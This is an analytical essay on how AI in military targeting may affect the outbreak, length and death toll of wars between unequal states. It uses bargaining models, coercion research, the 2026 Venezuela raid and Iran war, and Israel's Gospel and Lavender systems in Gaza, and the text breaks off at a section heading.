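Some wars start between governments that understand each other well, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces many of these to promises that nobody can enforce. A weak state might expect to fall far behind once its rival has connected AI to its forces. The rival can promise not to exploit its lead, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is ahead. The weak state may then prefer to fight while its chances are better.

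According to Powell, if both sides care enough about the long run, a declining state launches a preventive war when Δ(1 − d) > d, or equivalently d < Δ/(1 + Δ). Here Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the stake that a war destroys. If AI raises the rival's chance from 0.8 to 0.9, the declining state attacks only if war would destroy less than about 9 percent of the stake. If AI raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold is about 29 percent.

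A state with only a one-in-five chance of winning a war can lose no more than that chance. However good its rival's AI becomes, it would not start a preventive war that destroyed more than a sixth of the stake. Fear of falling behind in AI is therefore a stronger motive for war between near equals than between very unequal states.

The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and waiting to be attacked lowers it by f, Powell finds that no deal is safe when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stake that war would destroy. With f at 0.1, bargaining breaks down if d is less than about 17 percent. AI may matter more here because software that can help a state hit most of an enemy's launchers in the first hours makes f larger. The weaker side then has to fire its missiles early or expect to lose them.

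T. V. Paul's 1994 book *Asymmetric Conflicts* studies six wars that the weaker side began: Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, Pakistan's war with India in 1965, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The attackers mostly had limited aims and hoped to present the stronger side with a fait accompli. A great-power backer, an insecure government at home or a short-lived advantage in offensive weapons also made an attack more likely.

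Japan in 1941 comes closest to Powell's account. Its navy was about 70 percent the size of the American navy, and its planners expected that share to fall to around 30 percent by 1944 as American shipyards filled their orders. Egypt in 1973 is a better guide to what a weak state might do with new technology. Its army crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and at first did not try to advance much beyond their range. Drones with cheap onboard AI might give a weak state a similar opening against a neighbour that has not yet learned to stop them. However, Paul chose only cases in which the weaker side attacked, so his book doesn't show how often weak states had the same reasons to attack but stayed at peace.

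In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Powell's reasoning to frontier AI itself. They consider whether American companies might build systems good enough at most mental work to upset the balance of power. Rivals might attack to prevent this even if the feared advantage is technically impossible, because they would act on their beliefs. An American promise of restraint would be hard to trust, since the gains from breaking it could exceed any penalty, and the officials who made it might be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest also think a rival needs much less reassurance if it is unsure whether the United States will get such an advantage or would use it.

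Their argument fits China or Russia better than a small state, which cannot stop American AI development. A small state could more plausibly attack a neighbour that was about to receive American or Chinese systems.

The stronger state can have the same motive if the weaker one is catching up. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, in Political Violence at a Glance, explains that Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied which changes in power are large and rapid enough to cause a preventive war. Getting a nuclear weapon is the clearest case, and downloading a better language model shifts power far less.

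### Do weak states believe cheap threats?

*Coercion, Survival, and War* (Haun 2015) finds that weak states have resisted about half of American attempts to coerce them since 1945, and that half of those failures led to war, or about one attempt in four. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) puts the success rate of coercion by strong states in general at a third. The reasons these threats fail so often matter a good deal if AI makes threats easier to carry out.

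Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016), in *Cheap Threats Has Arrived*, a summary of a book on American threats between 1945 and 2007, argues that these threats fail because the United States can use force so easily. It fights with volunteers, contractors, distant aircraft and borrowed money, so a president can bomb a country with little sacrifice at home. A threat to bomb is therefore weak evidence that the president cares about the outcome. Pfundstein Chamberlain found that the United States always carried out its threats when the target refused to change course, so targets had no reason to doubt that the bombing would start. They expected the Americans to lose interest afterwards.

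On this account AI makes threats less effective. American threats worked 55 percent of the time during the Cold War, in Pfundstein Chamberlain's data, and 25 percent of the time afterwards, when force was cheaper. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these rates rest on nineteen cases, six successes out of eleven and two out of eight. He disputes three of the Cold War successes:

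- No evidence exists that the American nuclear threat of 1953 ever reached China.
- Syrian tanks left Jordan in 1970 because many broke down and the Jordanians fought hard.
- The bombing of Hanoi in 1972 produced almost the same terms that North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier.

Without those three the Cold War rate is 27 percent, and the decline disappears.

Sechser also finds the reasoning odd, because if force is so cheap for the United States, no one has reason to expect it to stop. The political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) goes further, suggesting that cheap signals might coerce better than costly ones because a state can more easily act on them. In Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she names three advantages of armed drones: they can be used throughout a long conflict, they make precise punishment certain, and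 they change the relative costs of war. A government that can watch and strike for years without losing anyone does not need to prove that it would accept losses.

During the Libyan war of 2011, President Obama said that he would not send ground troops, and Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, held out. Sechser concludes that this was because the United States could bomb Libya with little sacrifice but could not occupy it that way. Similarly, AI probably makes a threat to destroy a radar or kill a general more believable, but adds little to a threat to take over a country, because that still requires soldiers on the ground.

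Weak states also have a reason to resist threats they believe, since giving in once may invite further demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong states could overcome this by asking for less or paying compensation, but that their strength makes them more likely to underestimate how much the weak state fears for its reputation. Pauly's related explanation is that targets expect punishment even if they comply. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the leader who had agreed to do so. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more believable and promises of restraint less so, but it tests this only on American citizens' responses to an imagined dispute with China, a situation very different from that of a cornered government.

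AI seems most likely to worsen this last problem. If a strong state can watch an opponent constantly and strike it with little loss to itself, it can return with a new demand next year, and the opponent knows this. Better targeting does not make the strong state's promise to stop making demands more believable. The evidence for this judgement is thin, because all these success rates come from a few dozen crises that scholars classify differently.

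### When someone shoots down a drone

Uncrewed weapons can also change what happens after the first shot. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg ran the same simulated crisis several times to test whether the missing crew explained the difference.

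He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as American planners responding to a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan, which was an American ally, and its hostile neighbour Katunia. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that its crew of four had died. Everything else was identical, and each team had thirty minutes to write a response plan.

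None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and members joked about billing Katunia for the aircraft. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and an Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of these three teams also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

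Seven games is a very small sample. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is about one in 35. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident, offering five responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crew had survived.

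All the players were Americans with military experience, and civilian leaders may weigh public anger differently. The game tested only one round of retaliation because the enemy could not respond. Lin-Greenberg also reports from another game that players may be more willing to shoot at a rival's drones because they expect a mild response. Lin-Greenberg (2025), *The Remote Revolution*, and MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* combine the two effects: leaders use force in more situations, but the resulting clashes are less likely to grow. This would mean more incidents between states, but not necessarily more wars.

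The finding is only partly reassuring for unequal states. It concerns a machine that the enemy shoots down, and a strong state that loses only a machine can easily choose not to retaliate. But a drone strike can kill a weak state's soldiers, and in these results losing people made players want to retaliate.

### Caracas and Tehran

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas and flew him to New York. No Americans died, while Cuba and Venezuela each reported dozens of dead soldiers and security personnel. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said the military used Claude both in preparing the operation and during it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), which summarises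 a Wall Street Journal report, mentions AI-enabled targeting that helped bomb several sites in the city. The targeting could have used Claude, Maven's image recognition, or both.

Both accounts cover the raid but not the decision to launch it. Washington had been building up to that decision for months. It doubled its reward for Maduro to $50 million in August 2025, moved warships into the Caribbean and began to attack boats that it said carried drugs. An American president had already been willing to remove a foreign ruler by force without AI, and with far heavier American losses. In December 1989, President George H. W. Bush sent about 27,000 troops to Panama to remove Manuel Noriega, whom American prosecutors had also charged with drug offences. Twenty-three American soldiers died.

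By 2026 the United States could expect to lose much less than before by moving against Maduro, and on the bargaining model lower expected losses make a strong state readier to take the risk. It is unclear how much of this change came from AI. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited months of intelligence work on where Maduro lived and how he moved. The operation also needed commandos, helicopters, and aircraft that could suppress Venezuela's air defences. A language model may have helped staff sort the intelligence, but the United States would probably still have had the means and the wish to act without it.

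Maduro seems to have understood American power when he refused to leave, since a carrier group was off his coast. Fearon notes that governments find some disputes hard to settle by dividing what is at stake, such as who sits on a throne, and the presidency of Venezuela was one of these. Powell argues that such cases are really commitment problems, and this one fits, because any deal would have required Maduro to give up the office that protected him and then rely on a government that had offered a reward for his capture. After the raid, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and negotiated with Washington over oil, so the use of force seems to have won concessions that the threat had not.

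Even less is publicly known about the decision to attack Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have described AI's role only in fighting the war, not in the decision to start it. AI could have influenced that decision through the estimates of time and losses that planners gave the president, but those estimates are secret.

However, President Trump banned Anthropic's products the day before the attack. This circumstantial evidence suggests that he didn't consider Claude a condition for going to war. The order didn't remove Claude from Maven immediately, so it proves little about what the staff needed.

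The attack had strong enough motives without AI. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a government that fears a rebuilt programme has the reason for preventive war that Powell describes. Iran's leaders had lived through that bombing and watched the raid on Caracas eight weeks before the attack, so they are unlikely to have underrated American aircraft and missiles. They may have doubted that the United States would keep going, or expected that a concession would bring further demands, and a larger American AI advantage would not have changed either belief.

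The stronger side may also have been mistaken. The Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last, as its AI chief later said. In the model, this amounts to an estimate of c₁ that was too low. A strong state that believes its costs are 0.05 when they are really 0.15 will demand too much, just as one whose costs have truly fallen would. Leaders who expect AI to keep the costs of a war low can therefore start one whose costs turn out to be high.

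### Why conflict counts cannot settle the question

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, recorded 61 state-based conflicts in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946. It counts fighting over territory or government as a state-based conflict if it involves at least one state and kills at least 25 people in a year. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite the 2024 total as one sign that relations between great powers are growing less stable.

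Frontier AI cannot explain that record. The programme had already counted 59 conflicts in 2023, then a record, and classified networks had no frontier models until late 2024. The United States and a few others were the main users of older image recognition before that. Most of the 61 conflicts are civil wars in which neither side has much AI of any sort.

A count of conflicts also leaves out the outcomes that matter most for the bargaining argument. If a weak state gives up a disputed island after seeing a rival's new software, no one dies and Uppsala records nothing. Nor does it record wars that AI deterred. The Caracas raid passes the 25-death threshold for a conflict but falls far short of the 1,000 deaths that researchers usually require for a war. If easier use of force brings more raids and fewer long wars, the number of conflicts could rise while the number of wars falls.

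Wars that strong states start against much weaker ones are also too rare for a trend to show quickly. If strong states start an average of one a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in four years, at least double the usual rate, about one time in twenty. Even a clear rise would not show that AI was the cause, because the states with the best AI also have the most aircraft, satellites and missiles, and they had most of these before they had the AI.

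## Does AI make unequal wars shorter?

AI probably shortens the phase of heavy destruction, but it does much less to settle the dispute. In the Second World War and Vietnam, up to six months could pass between collecting intelligence on a target and bombing it, according to an expert quoted by Fortune (2026). AI has cut that delay sharply. Yet the United States and Iran were still exchanging fire nine months after American forces hit a thousand targets in a day, while half of the wars between states from 1816 to 1991, most of them fought without computers, lasted less than six months. The attacker's aim seems to explain the length of recent wars better than its software does.

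### What brings a war to an end

Few wars end because one side can no longer fight. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) starts from Fearon's idea that governments fight because they disagree about their relative strength, and treats war as the way they learn what it is. In the model, two states bargain over a stake. If one refuses the other's offer, they fight a battle over one military objective, both suffer losses, and the side that refused makes the next offer. A state that loses all its objectives loses the whole stake. Only one state knows the true odds of winning a battle. If both knew, they would settle at once.

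The uninformed state learns from battles, whose results can't be faked but depend partly on luck, and from the opponent's offers, which may be bluffs. The war ends when the two sides' expectations are so close that they would learn too little from more fighting to justify the losses. This can happen even if neither side believes it will lose. A weak state can even gain from a short war it has no chance of winning, if the stronger side slightly overrates it.

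A war can also end because one side loses the means to continue, as Iraq's government did in 2003, or because the stakes change, as they did for Portugal when its officers overthrew the government that was fighting in Africa.

Faster targeting allows more battles each week, so both sides should learn sooner, but a side that nearly always wins learns little from each victory. Suppose a strong state thinks its opponent is equally likely to be brittle, in which case the strong state wins 80 percent of battles, or tough, in which case it wins 60 percent. A victory raises its estimate that the opponent is brittle from 50 to only 57 percent, while a defeat lowers it to 33 percent. Statistical tests in Slantchev (2004) support the prediction that stronger attackers revise their expectations more slowly. Air strikes are an extreme case, because a bomb destroys a radar just as easily whether the government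 that owns it would give in next week or hold out for years. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from thousands of successful strikes about how long the government would hold out.

Slantchev's model also assumes that both sides will keep any deal they make. *How Wars End* (Reiter 2010) gives equal weight to the fear that they won't. This is the commitment problem, which Powell uses to explain why some wars start.

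### What predicts a war's length

*The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) found that strategy, terrain and military capabilities mattered more to a war's length than the type of government. It also found that strategic surprise made little difference on average, which weakens the case that a devastating first day would end a war early. A later article, *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, corrected the accuracy reported for Bennett and Stam's model, but the model still beat a naive forecast.

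Slantchev's 2003 talk *How Initiators End Their Wars* covers 104 wars, which lasted 14 months on average, with a median of 5.6 months. The longer a war lasts, the worse the side that started it tends to do. Slantchev estimates that a war between equal armies can be expected to last roughly three times as long as one between the most unequal armies, and that rough terrain lengthens wars by much more. Unequal wars were therefore usually short well before AI.

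Slantchev measured inequality by counting soldiers, which, like Arreguín-Toft's measure, understates the gap between the United States and Iran. His predictions are also off by ten months on average, a large error when the average war lasts fourteen. Long argues in *Time Present and Time Past* that a history of conflict between two states lengthens their wars because leaders can get fewer settlements accepted at home. The United States and Iran have such a history, having been enemies since 1979.

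### Faster destruction and the price of peace

Bombing can destroy a great deal without changing the terms a government will accept. Suppose a weak government values what the attacker demands at 100 and thinks it has an even chance of outlasting the attacker, so refusing is worth 50. The attacker can destroy targets worth 40 to the government. Because 40 is less than 50, the government refuses, whether it would lose those targets in a month or a year. Once it has lost 30 of the 40, conceding would save only 10, so it has less reason to concede than it did at the start. Faster targeting brings it to that point sooner. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that people yield to the prospect of more damage, and an attacker that works quickly through its target list soon has less left to threaten.

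Speed can still help if fast strikes convince the government to concede while it still has something to lose. If the opening strikes convince it that its chance of outlasting the attacker is 30 percent, refusing is worth 30 and conceding saves nearly 40, so it gives in. Strikes can also lower the chance itself by destroying the weapons the government uses to hurt the attacker. A naval blockade works differently because it does new harm every month the ships stay, and it doesn't depend on a target list.

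Killing leaders is another way to try to end a war sooner, but it can remove the people who could have made peace. The opening strikes on Iran killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and eight days later Iran's clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. In his first public remarks, Mojtaba called for the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Gulf's oil, to stay closed. An earlier edition of Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records the death in March of Ali Larijani, who ran the Supreme National Security Council and had once been Iran's chief nuclear negotiator.

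It is unclear how much this delayed a settlement. Larijani had ruled out talks at the start of March, but Iran still found people to agree to a ceasefire in April and sign a memorandum in June. The raid on Caracas eight weeks earlier had also removed a ruler, but his deputy chose to negotiate. The same military used much the same software in both countries and ended up with a bargaining partner in Venezuela and a harder opponent in Iran.

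### The Iran war from February to December 2026

According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, President Trump's stated goals were to eliminate Iran's ballistic missiles, "annihilate" its navy, end its support for allied armed groups and make sure it never got a nuclear weapon. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government, and a few days later demanded unconditional surrender.

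By 3 March a commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). On 21 March Trump threatened to bomb Iran's energy infrastructure unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours, then postponed the attack twice. On 24 March Israeli television reported that Washington had sent a 15-point peace plan through Pakistan. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began firing missiles at Israel on 28 March. On 3 April Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter, and the United States lost more aircraft while rescuing the crew. Iran rejected the American plan on 6 April and sent back ten points of its own. Two days later the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, which Trump later extended indefinitely.

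Talks in Islamabad failed on 11 April, and the next day Trump announced a blockade of shipping through the strait. In June, after Iran had fired on American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell oil immediately, according to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026).

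The memorandum held for about a week. American forces struck Iran on 26 June over an alleged drone attack on a merchant ship, Iran fired back, and by 29 June the two sides had agreed to stop, according to The Irish Times' *US and Iran agree to stop tit-for-tat strikes* (2026). Iran then attacked ships that were using a route near the Omani coast instead of the one through its own waters. The United States struck more than 170 targets in response, according to The Week's *Strait of Hormuz standoff* (2026), and on 8 July Trump said the ceasefire was over. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes another pause by August, but no lasting agreement. The 60 days ran out on 17 August, and a week later Washington announced new sanctions.

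| Stage | What Washington wanted | What it had at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing, 28 February to 8 April | No missiles, navy, armed allies or nuclear weapon; a new government | Heavy damage to Iran's forces; a new supreme leader in the same system; a closed strait |
| Blockade and talks, April to June | An open strait and a nuclear deal | A temporary memorandum, with sanctions relief for Iran |
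| Renewed strikes, late June and July | Safe passage for ships | More attacks on American bases; another truce |
| Sanctions and blockade, from August | Concessions through economic pressure | A battered Iranian economy, no agreement, and continued attacks on tankers |

In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) reported that the blockade and Tehran's hard line had frozen the talks by mid-November. On 4 December an American aircraft apparently shot down an American F-16 over the strait by mistake. Over the next two days, a British shipping monitor recorded several more incidents involving tankers, most of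 them attacks. ABC News reported that the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a Qatari broadcaster "there is no trust" because the Americans had started a war or broken an agreement every time the two sides negotiated.

Washington's demands shrank over these nine months, and by September the central issue was a strait that had been open the day before the war. Iran's demands grew even as it lost radars and launchers, because it now wanted to control that strait and charge ships for using it. The blockade seems to have moved Iran further than the bombing did. By September, regional officials said, Tehran was willing to take the transit fees out of the main agreement because ending the blockade had become more urgent. But Iran might have withstood the blockade longer if bombing had not already damaged its economy, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

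The war also put pressure on the American government, though not in the way Mack described. American losses were small, but the closed strait raised fuel prices around the world, and software that protects pilots does little to help voters with those prices. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, which many observers attributed partly to the war's economic effects.

### Failure from the air, or a short campaign that did its job?

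In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 Noema essay, the defence analyst John Arquilla argues that AI-aided bombing failed in Iran as ordinary bombing had failed before. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, but that war ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany and still lost. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out for weeks, until aircraft stopped attacking the country's few large installations and began supporting militias on the ground. Air force generals have told Arquilla they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing work. He thinks it won't, because finding targets faster doesn't correct the mistake of trying to win by attacking an enemy's homeland.

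The history supports Arquilla fairly well and agrees with Pape's research. But he judges the campaign by whether it made Tehran submit, which was only one of Washington's stated aims. He had also reached much the same verdict during the bombing, in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026), which appeared when he thought a ground operation might be days away. Events since then have so far supported his view that bombing would not make Tehran submit, but they do not show that the software made no difference to the destruction.

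Defenders of the campaign point to its speed. American aircraft essentially neutralised Iran's air defences in the first 100 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, and the heavy bombing lasted 38 days, against 43 for the whole Gulf War and 78 for Kosovo. A slower campaign would have given Iran more time to hide launchers, repair air defences and disperse its stocks, and so might never have done as much damage. If American forces had struck the same 13,000 targets at a third of the rate, they would have finished around 21 June, a few days after the two sides signed the memorandum.

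That comparison also weakens the case for speed. The June deal depended on the strait, the blockade and the oil market, and a slower bombing campaign probably would not have delayed it much. The fast campaign led to about ten weeks of less fighting in the air, which spared American crews and probably many Iranians, but it did not produce a final settlement. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) lists an unresolved nuclear programme and dwindling American stocks among the results. In *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, the AI critic Gary Marcus paraphrases from memory a diplomat who thought that AI had helped with operations but not with strategy, a second-hand opinion that describes this record well.

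The US government says it is outlasting Iran. In August a State Department spokesman said Iran's economy was in free fall and Trump held all the cards, according to The Straits Times' *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (2026). Food prices in Iran had risen 128 percent in a year. Iranian officials were betting that Trump would not punish China and India for trading with them. If Iran gives in next spring, the war will look more like a success, but the main cause will be naval and financial pressure, not AI.

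How long the war lasted depends on what counts as its end. Washington has declared Operation Epic Fury over, while Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the armed conflict continues in law and in fact. Researchers who compile lists of wars often count a war as over once fighting has stopped for 30 days or more. Under such a rule, the April ceasefire might mean this conflict is recorded as a 39-day war with heavy losses on one side, and a later study could count it as evidence that AI makes wars short.

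### The aim or the technology?

Sullivan found that wars are shorter when the aim is something an army can take by force than when it requires the other side's cooperation. If war aims explain the length of recent wars better than AI does, then wars fought with similar AI software should differ in length according to their aims, and wars with similar aims should last about as long with AI as without it.

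| War | Attacker's main aim at the start | AI in targeting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, 1989 | Seize Noriega and replace his government | No | Two weeks |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Drive Iraq out of Kuwait | No | 43 days |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Bring the country under Russian control | Some, on both sides | In its fifth year |
| Iran, June 2025 | Damage the nuclear and missile programmes | Available to both attackers | 12 days |
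| Venezuela, January 2026 | Seize Maduro | Yes | Hours |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Disarm the state and change its government | Yes | More than nine months |

The two wars with Iran are the most useful pair to compare because the attackers, the opponent and most of the software were the same, and the wars were only eight months apart. In 2025 Israel and the United States mainly attacked nuclear and missile sites, accepted a ceasefire after twelve days, and left the government in place. Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz open. In 2026 they killed the supreme leader and called for an uprising, and Iran closed the strait. The larger aim gave Iran's rulers more reason to use this, their most damaging weapon. But they had also learned from the first war that a ceasefire with these opponents might not last, so the larger aim does not explain all of the difference.

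Panama and Venezuela are a closer comparison because the aims were more alike while the technology differed. American forces took two weeks to capture Noriega and a few hours to capture Maduro. Better intelligence, some of which AI may have processed, probably saved time in Venezuela, but in Panama American forces also had to defeat the army and replace the government. Both operations were short, so if AI helps with aims of this kind, it shortens wars that would be short without it.

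The war in Ukraine is a poor test of what happens when only one side has AI, because both armies use it and Western states supply the defender. But it does count against the belief that AI shortens wars in general. Russia began the war with about sixteen times Ukraine's score on Arreguín-Toft's measure, which multiplies troops by population. Arquilla writes that Ukraine's AI-guided drones have helped keep Russia's daily advance slower than that of the British on the Somme in 1916. When AI helps a defender stop an attacker, it prolongs the war, which the defender prefers to losing quickly.

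Ukraine also complicates the argument about aims. Russia gave up its drive on Kyiv within weeks and concentrated on the east and south, yet the war went on. Washington's aims in Iran also shrank without ending the war. Starting with a small aim seems to keep a war short, but reducing a large one later does not, perhaps because the opponent no longer believes that the attacker will stop there. Opponents can also differ in how much they can harm the attacker. Venezuela, unlike Iran, had no strait to close, and that could explain its short war just as well as the narrow aim does.

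Data from future wars will not separate these causes soon. *Explaining War Termination* (Chan 2003) compared 23 interstate wars from 1945 to 1992 and found that short wars have different causes from long ones, so a single factor is unlikely to account for both. Similar wars also vary greatly in length. Judging by the scatter in Slantchev's data, a researcher would need roughly 60 wars with AI and 60 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference even if AI halved the length of wars. His 104 wars span 175 years, so at that rate another 60 would take about a century.

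A better comparison would follow each side's terms within a single war. For the Iran war, these are recorded in the 15-point plan of March, Iran's ten points in April, the June memorandum and the phased proposals of September. If faster strikes shorten wars by making the weaker side concede, Iran's terms should have softened within weeks of the heaviest bombing. If Washington's aim matters more, they should have softened when it dropped a demand that threatened the government's survival. The public record supports the second explanation, since Iran rejected the 15 points after more than five weeks of bombing and signed in June, when the deal left its rulers in power and let them sell oil. Historians with the full texts and the minutes of the talks could check whether the bombing had moved Iran's terms in ways its public replies did not show.

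## Does AI make unequal wars deadlier?

Software that shortens the heavy bombing can still increase deaths, because the toll depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm each one does. In October 2023 Israel bombed Gaza at about eight times the daily pace of its 2014 war there, and daily deaths rose almost sixfold. AI helped find targets at that pace. But commanders' limits on civilian deaths and the age of their staff's information explain more of the civilian toll in Gaza and Iran than any known software error.

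### Deaths per strike and the number of strikes

The death toll of an air campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike. The civilian toll is that total multiplied by the share of the dead who are civilians. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Deaths | Civilian share | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
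| Deaths per strike halve | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| They halve, with five times the strikes | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
| The civilian share halves as well | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |

In a campaign that would otherwise kill 2,000 people, halving the deaths per strike saves 1,000 lives if nothing else changes. But if the attacker also strikes five times as often, the total rises to 5,000, and more civilians die than before even if their share of the deaths halves. With five times the strikes, deaths per strike would have to fall by 80 percent to keep the total level. A defence ministry could therefore truthfully say that its strikes had never been so careful, even though they killed more people in total.

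This result depends on the attacker carrying out more strikes in total, which a faster pace doesn't guarantee. A slower campaign against the same Iranian targets would have used about as many bombs. Faster software raises the total when it cuts the work per target enough that the attacker adds new targets. Staff who need a week to build a file on one person will build files on senior commanders, but if a file takes a minute, they may also build them on the commanders' drivers.

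Two lawyers, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, describe this expansion in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). Software that looks for patterns can turn an oddly moving car, or a building that militants share with civilians, into a target. They add that a strike is technically precise if it hits what the crew aimed at, whatever the target turns out to be.

The number of deaths also depends on what the attacker would have done without the weapon. A guided bomb kills fewer people than shelling the whole street, but it adds deaths if the attacker would otherwise have left the target alone.

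### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military used two AI systems in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that with its new software it produced 100 a day and attacked half of them.

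In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. One officer, whom Vision of Humanity quotes, described his role as "a stamp of approval". He said he spent twenty seconds on each target, checking that it was a man because the armed groups do not recruit women.

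The investigation also reported an error rate of about 10 percent, which *AI at War* (Lamensch, 2026) repeats. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of the system after staff had checked a few hundred of the names by hand. The people misidentified included police officers, relatives of militants, men with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

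Applying the 10 percent error rate to the 37,000 people on the list gives 3,700, but that is not a count of people wrongly killed. Israeli forces did not attack many of the people on the list, the rate comes from a small sample, and the army changed the score at which a person counted as a militant. The figure also leaves out bystanders, who probably outnumbered the misidentified. The officers said that the army often attacked junior militants at home and accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each. If it had struck 1,000 homes and killed an average of two bystanders in each, 100 of the targets would have been the wrong men, and 2,000 bystanders would have died. Better recognition software would have helped only the 100 misidentified men and their families.

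The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts may be partly accurate, because the military described its procedure and the officers described their work. For example, an analyst who checked only that a target was male could formally meet the requirement to examine him.

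Later reporting put more weight on the rules for strikes. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, a December 2024 *New York Times* investigation, described an order issued on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, where earlier rules had usually allowed far fewer. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. The order came before the army approved wide use of Lavender, so the software did not cause the higher limit, but it did supply thousands of targets that officers could strike under it.

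In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then, so the named fighters made up 17 percent. The military disputed this. It had earlier claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters, which would be 38 percent. The civilian share was therefore between 62 and 83 percent. In the 2014 war, the UN counted about 2,250 Palestinian dead, 65 percent of them civilians. Neither estimate for the later war shows a clear improvement.

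The two wars also allow a rough comparison of strikes and deaths. Israel carried out about 6,000 air strikes in the seven weeks of the 2014 war. In the first six days of bombing in October 2023, it dropped about 6,000 bombs, and about 1,500 people died. That is 0.25 deaths per bomb, compared with 0.38 per air strike in 2014, while deaths per day rose from 44 to 250. One air strike can use several bombs, and the 2014 toll includes people who died in ground fighting. The fall in deaths per strike may therefore not be real, but the rise in daily deaths certainly is. Israel also had a much stronger motive to bomb heavily in 2023, after Hamas had killed about 1,200 people, and nobody knows how many of the extra strikes it could have carried out without the software.

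### Counting the dead in Iran

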